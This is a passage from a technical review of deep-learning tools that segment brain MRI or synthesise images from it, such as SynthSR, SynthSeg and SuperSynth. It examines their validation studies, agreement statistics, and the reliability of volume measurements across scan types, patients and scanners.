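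A tool that accepts any contrast can still give different measurements for different contrasts. *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements* compared two types of scan from each of 27 people. Whole-brain volume differed between the two by 4.2% on average with FreeSurfer and by 0.75% with SynthSeg. With SynthSeg, eight structures still differed significantly in volume, including the ventricles, thalamus and amygdala. A study that mixes scan types would still need to correct for these differences.

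SynthSeg may also understate shrinkage. *SIAM* tested it on artificial 1 mm T1-weighted scans of 20 people, with the cortex thinned by known amounts between 0.1 and 1 mm. On average, SynthSeg missed 68% of the grey matter loss, while FreeSurfer missed 24%. (The formula printed in the paper compares remaining volumes, but errors this large at 0.1 mm of thinning only make sense as a share of the loss.) All the tools overestimated small cortical volumes more than large ones, as would be expected if they fell back on typical anatomy. The images were sharp, so the test did not measure the additional effect of thick slices.

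DL+DiReCT, a free tool from the university hospital in Bern, also segments the scan directly, but the scan must be T1-weighted. A network labels the tissues and the regions of the cortex. A second program, DiReCT, then expands the white matter until it fills the grey matter around it, and the distance each point on the border travels is the cortical thickness at that point. To use the tool on a hospital FLAIR scan, a user would first have to make a synthetic T1 image, so the first two routes can also be used in sequence.

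### Adding a label for lesions

SynthSeg can segment scans with white matter lesions but doesn't label the lesions. *Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes* (Laso, Cerri and colleagues, 2023) introduced WMH-SynthSeg, which labels white matter hyperintensities and 36 brain regions. These hyperintensities are patches that look bright on FLAIR scans and are common in multiple sclerosis and in disease of the brain's small blood vessels.

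Fully random contrast makes such lesions harder to segment because the model can't learn that they are bright on FLAIR. The developers therefore tied lesion brightness to white matter brightness in the generator. Lesions are brighter than their surroundings when white matter is dark, as on a FLAIR scan, and darker when it is bright, as on a T1-weighted scan. This raised the Dice overlap for lesions on FLAIR scans from 0.54 to 0.62.

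WMH-SynthSeg also predicts a T1-weighted image and a bias field, but only as extra tasks during training, and it discards both. In 20 healthy children and adolescents, who should have had no lesions, the full network labelled an average of 950 cubic millimetres as lesion. The average was 1,150 without the brightness rule, and 1,850 when Laso and colleagues also removed the extra tasks and one term of the segmentation loss. Learning to synthesise an image may therefore help a network even when nobody takes measurements from the image.

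WMH-SynthSeg did less well in an outside test. In *Perceptual super-resolution in multiple sclerosis MRI*, Giraldo, Khan and colleagues (2024) simulated FLAIR scans with a slice spacing of 6 mm from real scans of people with multiple sclerosis. WMH-SynthSeg reached a Dice overlap of 0.35 with lesions outlined by hand, compared with 0.41 for SAMSEG and 0.47 for LST, two older programs tested on the same images. The FLAIR scans in the developers' overlap test had slices of 3 mm or less, which may explain much of the difference between the two tests.

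### Predicting the cortical surface

Labels with 1 mm voxels are too coarse for measuring a cortex that is less than 2 mm thick in places. *Recon-all-clinical* (2024) describes a pipeline in which a network instead estimates how far each voxel's centre lies from the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex, with negative values on the inner side of each surface. If two neighbouring centres are 1 mm apart and have values of −0.7 and 0.3 mm for one surface, that surface passes 0.7 mm from the first centre. Conventional geometry software then fits a continuous mesh for each surface through the points where its distance is zero.

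According to FreeSurfer's *recon all clinical* page, SynthSeg provides the volumes, SynthDist predicts the distances, and SynthSR makes a 1 mm image for visualisation. Because the image is only for viewing, a strange fold in it need not affect the thickness values, and a clean image does not show that they are right. The image's role is easy to misread, and *MRI-based cortical morphometry in traumatic brain injury*, a study that used the pipeline, describes SynthSR as converting the scans for morphometric analysis.

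The geometry software ensures that the surface is a well-formed sheet, but not that it is in the right place. With slices 5 mm apart, a narrow fold can lie mostly between two of them. *UNSURF* (2025) points out that wide spacing and patient movement often make the surface's position ambiguous, and that nobody had previously measured this uncertainty for hospital scans.

### SuperSynth combines the outputs

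In October 2025, the developers added SuperSynth to FreeSurfer's development version. As described by Iglesias, in *SuperSynth*, a single U-net takes a scan of any contrast and resolution and produces:

- labels for brain regions, white matter lesions and tissues outside the brain, such as bone and skin
- a registration, or alignment, to the MNI atlas, a standard map of the brain
- synthetic T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images with 1 mm voxels

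It also estimates the quality of its own segmentation and accepts scans of postmortem brains or single hemispheres. Unlike SynthSR, it does not inpaint lesions, which suits researchers who want to study them. But software that handles lesions poorly on a real T1-weighted scan may also do so on this synthetic one. The labels and images come from the same network, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is correct.

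Iglesias calls the network "loosely based" on a paper that was then in preparation. That paper, *A Modality-agnostic Multi-task Foundation Model for Human Brain Imaging* (Liu, Puonti and colleagues, 2025), describes a network called BrainFM, trained on eleven public collections with more than 5,000 images. At each training step, BrainFM receives four simulated scans of one person, with different contrasts and increasing damage, and has to recover the same anatomy from all of them. The generator also blends in brightness from that person's real scans, where these exist, to make the simulations more realistic.

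In one of Liu and colleagues' three test set-ups, BrainFM's synthetic T1 had an average brightness error of 0.015 from a T1-weighted scan, 0.025 from FLAIR and 0.050 from CT. A network with the same design but without the group's pretraining had errors of 0.025, 0.034 and 0.075. The Dice overlap for brain regions was 0.85 from T1-weighted scans and 0.83 from FLAIR. However, the reference labels came from running SynthSeg on each person's T1-weighted scan, so these scores measure agreement with SynthSeg rather than with the true anatomy. The group also found that BrainFM was "not adept at handling images with extensive pathology regions".

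None of this validates SuperSynth. BrainFM works on images with the skull removed and has no lesion label, whereas SuperSynth labels both skull and lesions. *SIAM*, which appeared in May 2026, states that SuperSynth had no publication or detailed technical description of its own. The published tests of SuperSynth come from developers of competing tools.

*SIAM* itself provides the most favourable of these. In 41 people scanned twice, SuperSynth's two segmentations overlapped by an average of 96.9% across nine structures, more than those of any other tool. In the test with artificial thinning, SuperSynth missed 46% of the grey matter loss, less than SynthSeg but more than FreeSurfer. It failed completely to label the skull on CT. All these tests used detailed research scans or simulations of them. On scans from a portable 64-millitesla machine, *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion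 for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution* (2026) found no significant difference between SuperSynth and a newer method, though the newer method did beat the low-field version of SynthSR.

### Sharpening a scan without changing its contrast

SMORE learns from the scan it improves. In a scan with voxels of 1 × 1 × 6 mm, each slice is sharp in two directions. The program cuts patches from the slices, blurs them in one direction to imitate the thick slices, and trains a network to undo the blur. It then applies the network across the slices to sharpen the third direction. Because the network is not trained on other brains, it cannot add their anatomy to the image. The method assumes that fine detail looks much the same in every direction, and it needs new training for every scan, which Giraldo and colleagues consider computationally demanding.

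Their own method, PRETTIER, starts from networks built to sharpen colour photographs and feeds three neighbouring slices into the red, green and blue channels. The team adapted the networks with 344 scans of people with multiple sclerosis, using simulated slices 5 mm thick and 6 mm apart. The training loss compares brightness and more complex visual features, such as texture. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the better version of PRETTIER scored 0.80 for FLAIR scans and 0.89 for T1-weighted ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.86 for SMORE.

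Sharper images also helped the lesion programs. LST's Dice overlap rose from 0.47 on the thick-slice scans to 0.53 after PRETTIER, compared with 0.58 on the original sharp scans. SAMSEG's rose from 0.41 to 0.47, compared with 0.53 on the originals. PRETTIER recovered about half of the overlap lost with thick slices. However, the test scans were simulated in the same way as the training scans, so real scans may benefit less.

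### CAHAL and its comparison with SynthSR

*CAHAL* (Morell-Ortega, González-Cebrián and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the original contrast, but divides the work among 18 networks. The program chooses a network using the voxel's volume and the ratio of its shortest side to its longest, both calculated from the voxel size in the scan's file. A scan with 1 × 1 × 5 mm voxels has a voxel volume of 5 cubic millimetres and a ratio of 0.2. A scan with 1.7 mm cubic voxels has almost the same voxel volume but a ratio of 1. The first scan needs sharpening in one direction and the second in all three, so they go to different networks.

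CAHAL works in native space, meaning it leaves the head in the position the scanner recorded. Each network calculates a correction and adds it to the resampled scan instead of generating a new image. Nothing limits the size of this correction, so the developers go too far when they call the design "structurally incapable of replacing anatomical structures". Elsewhere they say only that it is less prone to hallucination.

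The developers compared CAHAL with SynthSR and SuperSynth on research scans that they had artificially degraded. The first row of the table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when an image's brightness is closer to the original's. The last row shows how well another program could distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original scans scored 0.96.

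| Measure | Degraded scan | SynthSR | SuperSynth | CAHAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, T1-weighted (decibels) | 29.6 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 40.5 |
| Dice overlap, T1-weighted | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.855 | 0.886 |
| Dice overlap, FLAIR | 0.883 | not tested | 0.864 | 0.944 |
| Separation of Alzheimer's disease | 0.66 | not tested | 0.85 | 0.93 |

CAHAL's lead is large, but the team degraded the test scans with the same procedure they had used in training, and they acknowledge that this may favour CAHAL. The images for the T1-weighted rows came from only ten people, and those for the last row from twenty.

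PSNR also penalises changes in contrast, which SynthSR is partly designed to make. From the mildest to the most severe degradation, the degraded scans' score fell from 32.2 to 27.9 decibels, while SynthSR's fell only from 25.1 to 24.9. Most of SynthSR's deficit therefore has little to do with slice thickness and probably reflects the different appearance of its output. The developers matched the average brightness, but that does not remove such a difference. They also write that SuperSynth scored below the degraded scans at every level, but in their own figures it scored slightly higher on the coarsest scans, at 28.4 against 27.9.

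Dividing the work among networks explains only a small part of the lead. A single CAHAL network reached 38.1 decibels. Sorting scans by voxel volume raised this to 38.5, and sorting them by shape as well raised it to 40.5. The rest of the lead comes from features that all the versions share, such as keeping the contrast and training on the same kind of degradation used in the test.

The results for volumes and lesions are harder to explain by contrast alone. SuperSynth overestimated hippocampal volume at every level of degradation, while CAHAL's average error stayed close to zero. In five people with multiple sclerosis, a lesion program did worse on SuperSynth's FLAIR images than on the degraded scans, and some lesions near the ventricles were missing. With CAHAL, the overlap stayed above 0.90. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a tool can evidently lose lesions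 even without an inpainting step.

### When an image is still useful

Measuring brain volumes or cortical thickness no longer requires a synthetic T1. SynthSeg and recon-all-clinical measure them from the original scan, which removes one possible source of error. Their measurements are not necessarily more accurate, however, and the results for artificial thinning show that direct segmentation can miss real change.

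A synthetic image is still needed for software that has no version for hospital scans, including many programs for specialised structures. It can also help when direct segmentation fails. *PhyMRI-SR* (2026) reports that 64-millitesla scans were too noisy for SynthSeg to label completely and reliably. WMH-SynthSeg, which was trained with such noise, did better. In 12 people with multiple sclerosis, Laso and colleagues found that hippocampal volumes from portable T1-weighted scans had a correlation of 0.89 with those from a 3-tesla scanner.

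SynthSR is built to remove lesions, so a researcher who wants to measure them needs the original scan or a tool designed to preserve them.

| Tool | Input | Output | Lesions | Availability | Tests by other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthSR | Any MRI contrast, CT | 1 mm T1-weighted image | Inpaints them | FreeSurfer | Several, including CAHAL's |
| SynthSeg | Any MRI contrast, CT | Labels, volumes | Tolerates them, no label | FreeSurfer, Matlab | *SIAM*, on research scans |
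| WMH-SynthSeg | Any MRI contrast | Labels, including lesions | Labels them in white matter | FreeSurfer | Giraldo and colleagues, on simulated thick slices |
| recon-all-clinical | Any MRI contrast | Cortical surfaces, thickness, volumes | No label; display image inpaints them | FreeSurfer | Used in a brain injury study, not validated there |
| SuperSynth | Any MRI contrast | Labels, atlas registration, three 1 mm images | Labels them, no inpainting | FreeSurfer 8.2.0 | *SIAM*, CAHAL and a low-field study, all by developers of other tools |
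| SMORE | Scan with thick slices | Sharper scan, same contrast | No removal step | Public code | Giraldo and colleagues, on simulated thick slices |
| PRETTIER | FLAIR or T1-weighted | Sharper scan, same contrast | Aims to preserve them | Public code | None known |
| CAHAL | FLAIR or T1-weighted | 1 mm scan, same contrast | Aims to preserve them | Public code and models announced | None known |

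## How closely do the measurements match those from a research scan?

The most direct test of SynthSR uses people who have had both a hospital scan and a research-grade scan. The same program measures brain volumes in the research scan and in the synthetic T1 that SynthSR makes from the hospital scan. If both scans come from one session, the brain has had no time to change, so any difference in volume must come from the scans, SynthSR or the measuring program.

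### What the statistics measure

Suppose the left hippocampi of five people measure 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8 mL on their reference scans, and every synthetic T1 gives a value 0.3 mL higher. The correlation is exactly 1, because the pairs fall on a straight line, but the bias is 0.3 mL, about 9% of the average reference volume.

In practice, the difference varies from person to person. The limits of agreement take this scatter into account:

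bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

With a standard deviation of 0.1 mL, the limits would be 0.1 and 0.5 mL, and one patient's synthetic volume could be too large by any amount in that range. Researchers often draw each difference against the average of the two volumes, in a Bland–Altman plot, to see whether the bias depends on size. Some studies instead report the root mean square error (RMSE), which combines both kinds of error:

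RMSE² = bias² + (standard deviation of the differences)²

A reader who knows the bias and the RMSE can therefore work out the scatter.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation between people by the total variation, which includes measurement error. Its absolute-agreement form also counts a constant shift as error. The five reference volumes have a variance of 0.1, so the ICC is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3² / 2) = 0.69,

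although the correlation is still 1.

Both scores also depend on who is in the study. If the synthetic volumes have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 mL and the true volumes have a standard deviation of 0.3 mL, the correlation will be about 0.83. In a group whose true volumes vary twice as much, it will be about 0.95, although the measurements are no more accurate. Ventricle size varies widely between adults, so a high correlation is easier to reach for the ventricles than for the hippocampus.

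Volumes also contain no information about position. If an outline of 2,000 voxels misses 200 at one end of a structure and wrongly includes 200 at the other, the volume is exactly right but the Dice overlap is 0.9. Programs can therefore rank differently on volume and on overlap. *Enabling new insights from old scans by repurposing clinical MRI archives* (Goebl, Wingrove and colleagues, 2025) compared programs that outline multiple sclerosis lesions. SAMSEG had a higher median Dice overlap with experts' outlines than WMH-SynthSeg (0.50 against 0.39), but WMH-SynthSeg's total lesion volumes were closer to the experts'.

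### What image-similarity scores miss

Many papers compare the brightness of the two images instead of measuring anything in them. In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on generated medical images and found that the most common scores were the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the structural similarity index (SSIM). Liu and colleagues used both, along with the average brightness error, to compare BrainFM's synthetic images with SynthSR's.

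PSNR depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference in brightness over all voxels, and on the highest possible brightness (MAX):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a brain has 1.3 million voxels. One synthetic image is perfect except for 350 voxels at the edge of a hippocampus, which look like the wrong tissue and are off by 0.3. These voxels make up a tenth of the hippocampus. The image's mean squared error is 350 × 0.3² / 1,300,000, or 0.000024, which gives a PSNR of 46 decibels. Another image has every border in the right place but is 0.05 too bright throughout. Its mean squared error is 0.0025 and its PSNR is 26 decibels. The first image has a much higher PSNR, but the second would probably give the more accurate hippocampal volume.

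SSIM compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, typically 11 voxels wide, and averages the results. It is less sensitive than PSNR to a uniform change in brightness, but the average still hides an error in a small structure. Khateri, Vasylechko and colleagues (2025) note in *MRI Super-Resolution with Deep Learning* that methods tuned to match each voxel's brightness often achieve a high PSNR even though their images are too smooth.

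Deo and colleagues tested another family of scores, which measure how realistic a set of images looks without needing a reference image. When the team distorted the boundaries of brain tumours, nearly all the scores failed to detect the change. The scores also ranked image generators differently from a test of how well a segmentation program worked on the generators' images. The experiments did not include PSNR or SSIM, so the case against those two is based on how they are calculated.

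Brightness scores also worsen when the reference simply looks different from the scans used in training, so *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution* compares the volumes of structures.

### Why artificially blurred scans are an easy test

When testers blur and downsample a sharp scan, they can compare a tool's output with a perfectly aligned original, but they choose how the scan is degraded. In a clinical scan, the patient may move between slices, and the operator may leave gaps or use a contrast for which no sharp version exists. Khateri and colleagues warn of significant artefacts when the real degradation differs from the one a method assumes.

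The test is easiest when developers blur the training and test scans in the same way, as CAHAL's developers did. A good result then shows that the network can undo that particular blur. Such a result is useful for comparing versions of a network, but it can't show how large the errors will be in a hospital.

Some tests use real patients' scans but simulate the thick slices. *Deep learning-based synthetic brain MRI for the assessment of regional atrophy patterns* (Riedel, Schramm and colleagues, 2026) used patients' scans from a Munich hospital, but made the 4 mm axial FLAIR images from 1 mm 3D ones. The paper lists this as a limitation, because a scan acquired in thick slices may be worse.

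### The Massachusetts General Hospital test

Iglesias and colleagues processed 9,146 hospital scans from patients with memory complaints. They excluded only scans that had more than three dimensions or seemed to cover just part of the head. Only 435 scans (under 5%), from 41 patients, had a reference to compare against.

For the hippocampus, the correlation was 0.76 for single scans and 0.89 when the team took the median of all of a patient's scans. The table gives the correlations for each slice spacing and for these medians.

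| Structure | Up to 4 mm (197 scans) | 4 to 6 mm (110 scans) | Over 6 mm (128 scans) | Median per patient (41 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White matter | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Cortical grey matter | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Subcortical grey matter | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Ventricles | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hippocampus | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Amygdala | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
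| Thalamus | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Putamen | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Pallidum | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation that two measurements have in common. For the hippocampus, this share falls from 79% with slices up to 4 mm apart to 31% above 6 mm. For the amygdala, it falls from 64% to 14%, so a single scan with widely spaced slices contains little information about how one person's amygdala compares with another's. The scans also differed in contrast and orientation, and the analysis did not separate these effects from that of spacing, so spacing may not explain the whole decline.

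Taking the median helps because random errors partly cancel. With an average of 10 or 11 scans per patient, the median should have raised the hippocampus correlation to about 0.95 if the errors were independent, but the observed correlation was 0.89. This rough estimate suggests that a patient's scans share some of their error. For example, a faulty outline on the reference scan would distort the comparison with every scan of that patient. SynthSR may also get the same unusual anatomy wrong each time. Adding more scans would not remove either error.

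Treating the 435 scans as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.80 for the correlation of 0.76, but the scans are not independent, so the true interval must be wider. For the per-patient correlation of 0.89, a standard calculation with 41 pairs gives an interval of 0.80 to 0.94.

Iglesias and colleagues call the reference volumes "ground truth", but FreeSurfer estimated those volumes and can make errors. Errors that affect only one of the two images lower the correlation. If FreeSurfer makes the same mistake on both images of an unusual brain, the correlation can rise because the two volumes agree even though both are wrong.

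The biggest gap in the hospital test is that it reports only Pearson correlations, which cannot show whether measurements are consistently too high or too low. Riedel and colleagues later wrote that the developers had validated SynthSR with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), but the developers' paper doesn't report one. In a separate test on 5 mm FLAIR scans, Iglesias and colleagues found that the synthetic hippocampi were slightly too large, and attributed this to smoothing between distant slices.

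### Ageing curves from hospital scans

The other 8,711 scans had no reference, so Iglesias and colleagues checked the collection less directly, by looking for known effects of age. They corrected the volumes for sex and head size, then fitted a flexible curve to the median volume at each age. White matter volume peaked at about age 30, grey matter began to decline earlier, and ventricle volume followed a strongly curved path. The thalamus started to shrink before the hippocampus and amygdala. The curves looked much like those from a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 research scans.

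This is good evidence that the method can recover average patterns in a large group. Random errors have little effect on a curve built from thousands of scans, and a bias that is the same at every age moves the curve up or down without changing its shape. The curves therefore cannot show how accurate any single measurement is.

The ageing curves are also weaker evidence for small structures than for large ones. Ageing affects many parts of the brain at once, and the ventricles are easy to measure even in thick slices. A network that generated a slightly shrunken amygdala whenever the ventricles were large would produce a convincing ageing curve for the amygdala without measuring it well. The paper compares the curves by eye, and its patients had memory complaints, so their curves would not necessarily match those of the general population exactly.

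### Volunteers and patients in Erlangen

*AI-Based Brain Volumetry Without MPRAGE?* (Singer, Möhle and colleagues, 2026) reports the average differences that the developers' hospital test left out. The team studied two groups at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. The first was 36 healthy volunteers with a median age of 24, who had an MPRAGE scan and T2-weighted and FLAIR scans with 3 mm slices in a single session. The second was 140 patients with multiple sclerosis, all over 50 and with at least five white matter lesions each, who contributed 170 routine examinations with an MPRAGE and a T2-weighted scan. After the team excluded 11 datasets because of movement, SynthSR produced an image in every remaining case.

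The team measured the images with AssemblyNet, a program that labels each voxel by a vote among 250 small networks. The table shows the average difference from the real MPRAGE scan and the correlation (r). The last column gives the standard deviation of the differences in patients, as a percentage of the real volume, calculated from the study's RMSE and average volumes.

| Structure | Volunteers: bias | Volunteers: r | Patients: bias | Patients: r | Patients: scatter |
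|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total brain | +2.3% | 0.99 | +3.9% | 0.97 | 2.4% |
| Grey matter | +5.2% | 0.99 | +6.0% | 0.98 | 2.5% |
| White matter | −2.3% | 0.95 | +0.3% | 0.94 | 4.3% |
| Frontal lobe | +6.8% | 0.96 | +7.4% | 0.98 | 4.1% |
| Temporal lobe | +7.4% | 0.97 | +6.7% | 0.94 | 4.7% |
| Cerebellum | +3.4% | 0.89 | +10.4% | 0.86 | 5.4% |
| Brainstem | −2.7% | 0.97 | −3.7% | 0.98 | 2.8% |
| Hippocampi | +1.7% | 0.91 | −1.9% | 0.89 | 4.9% |
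| Amygdalae | +4.7% | 0.73 | +2.1% | 0.88 | 5.9% |

The figures for the volunteers come from the text of the results. The abstract and one table give slightly different figures. In that table, the average difference in total brain volume is 52 mL and the RMSE is 41 mL, which is impossible because the RMSE cannot be smaller than the average difference.

Most of the correlations are above 0.9, and those for the hippocampi are close to the 0.89 that Iglesias and colleagues found with slices up to 4 mm apart. This agreement is encouraging because the two teams used different hospitals and measuring programs. But the grey matter volumes are 5 to 6% too large, even though their correlation is nearly perfect.

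For white matter in the patients, the average error was close to zero, and the real and synthetic volumes did not differ significantly (p = 0.45). But the differences between each patient's real and synthetic volumes had a standard deviation of 18 mL, or 4.3% of the real volume. White matter volume also varied less between patients on the synthetic images (standard deviation 46 mL) than on the real scans (53 mL). This would happen if the network drew uncertain borders closer to their usual position.

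The cerebellum's bias was three times as large in patients as in volunteers. The patients' average cerebellum was 13 mL smaller than the volunteers' on the real scans, but only 5 mL smaller on the synthetic images. The two groups differed in age, disease and scanning protocol, so the study cannot show which of these caused the difference in bias.

Singer and colleagues conclude that the regional differences are minor for assessing overall brain volume. They also conclude that the differences are systematic rather than random, but the scatter in the table contradicts this. The team stopped recruiting volunteers after 36 because early results showed little difference between real and synthetic volumes, and stopping for that reason can make agreement look better than it is. They acknowledge that their 3 mm slices are thinner than the 4 to 5 mm slices hospitals often use, so the errors in a typical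 archive may be larger.

### Where the extra volume comes from

Singer and colleagues attribute the largest errors to the folded surface of the brain, which thick slices record poorly. If a program counts the fluid in narrow grooves as tissue, that would explain part of the excess grey matter.

Slice thickness cannot be the only cause, because the excess also appears when the input has 1 mm voxels. Riedel and colleagues studied ten people with Alzheimer's disease, ten with frontotemporal dementia and ten healthy controls. They measured the images with AssemblyNet, as the Erlangen team did. In the Alzheimer's group, average brain volume was 1,063 mL on the real T1-weighted scan and 1,184 mL on a synthetic T1 made from a 1 mm FLAIR scan, an excess of 11%. The excess was 16% when the synthetic T1 was made from 4 mm coronal T2-weighted slices. The thicker slices may explain the increase from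 11% to 16%.

Some of the remaining error may come from the change of contrast, or from how a synthetic image's appearance affects AssemblyNet. The team repeated the measurements with the robust version of SynthSeg and again found larger volumes on the synthetic images. When they ran SynthSeg directly on the original scans, total brain volume differed significantly from the reference in only one comparison, so creating a synthetic T1 first seems to have made that measurement worse. On the original scans, however, SynthSeg tended to label too much of the brain as white matter and too little as grey.

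The bias also varied with diagnosis. In healthy controls, the excess was 5% with the 1 mm FLAIR scan and 7% with the T2-weighted one, about half the excess in the Alzheimer's group. Hippocampal volumes showed no significant bias in either dementia group. No single correction factor would therefore fit every structure, scan and patient. *SynthSR-generated 3D T1-weighted MRI from routine 2D clinical images*, a Japanese dementia study, also found that synthetic volumes were generally larger than real ones.

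### Why real and synthetic scans should not be mixed in follow-up

The Erlangen patients' total brain volume shows what these errors mean for one person. The average was 1,149 mL on the real scans and 1,195 mL on the synthetic ones, so the bias was 46 mL. The RMSE was 53 mL, which leaves a scatter of

√(53² − 46²) ≈ 27 mL,

or 2.4% of the real volume. The limits of agreement are 46 ± 1.96 × 27, or roughly −7 to +99 mL.

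Even in multiple sclerosis, the brain loses far less volume in a year than the bias or the scatter. *Thalamic volume differentiates multiple sclerosis from neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder* cites an average loss of 0.7 to 0.8% a year from earlier studies. *Comparative effectiveness of teriflunomide and ocrelizumab on smoldering activity in multiple sclerosis*, based on a Swiss patient cohort, found losses of 0.80% a year in people taking teriflunomide and 1.06% in those taking ocrelizumab. At 0.8% a year, a brain of 1,149 mL loses about 9 mL, so the bias equals five years of loss and the scatter equals about three.

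Suppose a patient's brain shrinks from 1,149 to 1,140 mL in a year. The table shows what a doctor would see, on average, with each combination of scans.

| First scan | Second scan | Measured volumes | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 1,149 → 1,140 mL | Loss of 9 mL |
| Synthetic | Real | 1,195 → 1,140 mL | Loss of 55 mL |
| Real | Synthetic | 1,149 → 1,186 mL | Gain of 37 mL |

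In the second row, one year of ordinary loss looks like six. In the third, the brain appears to grow.

Subtracting the average bias of 46 mL would remove most of the error for a group if its members resembled the Erlangen patients. For one person, the scatter would still leave an uncertainty of about ±53 mL, equivalent to nearly six years of volume loss. Some doctors' decisions may depend on much smaller changes. *Real-world brain volumetry in multiple sclerosis* treated any loss faster than 0.4% a year as pathological, which is less than 5 mL a year for a brain of this size. Twelve of its 62 patients exceeded that threshold.

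Singer and colleagues suggest using SynthSR to create a baseline from an older examination without an MPRAGE scan, for instance when a patient is about to start a new drug for Alzheimer's disease. If the later scans are real MPRAGE scans, this is the case in the second row of the table, and their own results are a strong reason not to do it.

### Can two synthetic scans show change?

Comparing two synthetic images of the same person is more reasonable, especially if the hospital used the same scanner and protocol both times, because a constant bias cancels out. The effect of the scatter depends on how much of it is specific to the person and how much varies from scan to scan.

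If SynthSR overestimates a patient's brain volume by the same 60 mL at every visit, the error cancels when the doctor subtracts one volume from the other. But if the 27 mL scatter is entirely independent between visits, the measured change has a standard deviation of √2 × 27, or 38 mL. About 95% of errors would then fall within 75 mL, equal to eight years of volume loss. The real error probably falls between these two cases, but a study with one pair of images per person cannot determine where. The Erlangen data included 170 examinations of 140 patients, so some patients were examined more than once, but the paper does not analyse change over time.

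No published study appears to have tested whether SynthSR accurately measures change within patients. Iglesias and colleagues propose this use and cite their experiment on scans taken before and after brain tumour surgery, but that experiment tested how well the scans could be aligned. Using synthetic images reduced the average distance between matching landmarks by 10 to 20%, which helps in comparing two scans but does not show that a measured loss of volume is correct.

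The closest evidence comes from MindGlide, a network that Goebl and colleagues developed to measure the brain and its lesions from a single scan, without a synthetic T1. They followed patients with secondary progressive multiple sclerosis who had both 1 mm 3D scans and scans with 3 mm slices at each visit. The table shows the yearly loss MindGlide measured from each scan type.

| Scan | Cortical grey matter | Deep grey matter |
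|---|---|---|
| 1 mm 3D T1-weighted | 0.46% | 0.52% |
| 3 mm T1-weighted | 0.30% | 0.51% |
| 3 mm T2-weighted | 0.26% | 0.47% |

With thick slices, MindGlide measured nearly the same loss in the deep grey matter as with 3D scans, but 36 to 45% less in the cortex. The 3D result is also an estimate, so the difference doesn't prove that the thick-slice result is wrong. It does suggest that thick slices can hide real change even when the method and scan type stay the same. SynthSR may do better or worse.

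Group comparisons were more robust. The patients were in a trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. On the 3D scans, MindGlide measured a cortical grey matter loss of 2.9 mL a year with placebo and 1.6 mL with the drug. On the thick-slice T2-weighted scans, it measured 1.8 and 0.7 mL. These losses were smaller, but the difference between the groups was similar, at 1.3 mL a year on the 3D scans and 1.1 mL on the T2-weighted scans. A trial can therefore detect a treatment effect with scans that may be too imprecise to guide one patient's treatment.

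In July 2026, a FreeSurfer user asked whether results from SuperSynth, the newer tool, were suitable for measuring change over three visits (Sharma, 2026, *SuperSynth Method and Longitudnal Analysis*). Iglesias, one of its developers, recommended a paper based on SynthSeg and described SuperSynth as "essentially the same method" with more outputs and better training data. The paper was probably *USLR* (Casamitjana, Sala-Llonch and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a tool for aligning a person's repeated scans. Similar methods may well behave similarly, but that does not establish how accurately SuperSynth measures change.

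## Do the results hold across scanners, field strengths and sites?

SynthSR accepts scans from almost any MRI machine, but its measurements may not be equally good on all of them. The tests in Boston and Erlangen each used scans from a single hospital. Researchers who pool scans from many hospitals need a usable image from each type of scanner, volumes that agree with a reference scan from the same scanner, and consistent results across machines. A usable image is the easiest of these to get, and in Erlangen SynthSR produced one from every dataset the team kept. There is much less evidence on whether two machines give the same result for the same person.

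### How site differences survive in a standard image

All of SynthSR's images share one format, so images from two hospitals can look interchangeable when their measurements are not. In the Munich dementia study, Alzheimer's patients' brains measured about 4% larger when the synthetic T1 came from 4 mm T2-weighted slices than when it came from a 1 mm FLAIR scan. If one hospital had archived the FLAIR scans and another the T2-weighted ones, this 4% gap would look like a difference between their patients.

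Other differences come from the scanner itself. If a slightly miscalibrated scanner stretches every head image by 1% in one direction, every measured volume increases by 1%. SynthSR cannot remove this error because it is trained to preserve the shape of the head.

Researchers often use statistics to try to remove site differences after scanning. A common method, ComBat, estimates how each scanner changes the average and spread of a group's measurements, then adjusts everyone's values. This can correct an average offset, but not an error that varies from person to person. In *Cross-vendor reliability of functional and structural brain connectivity in a travelling cohort*, healthy volunteers were scanned on a Siemens and a Philips machine, both at 3 tesla. ComBat reduced the scanner's effect on group averages but not on individual results. The study measured connections between brain regions,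 so it is only indirect evidence about volumes.

### Tests with travelling volunteers

The cleanest way to compare scanners is to scan the same people on each of them. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (2025) used 15 scans of one person to test FastSurfer, a neural-network alternative to FreeSurfer. On a single scanner, the volumes barely changed over five consecutive days. Across different scanners, the measured volume of the left hippocampus ranged from 4.16 to 4.53 mL and that of the right amygdala from 1.50 to 1.85 mL. The amygdala's range is about a fifth of its average volume.

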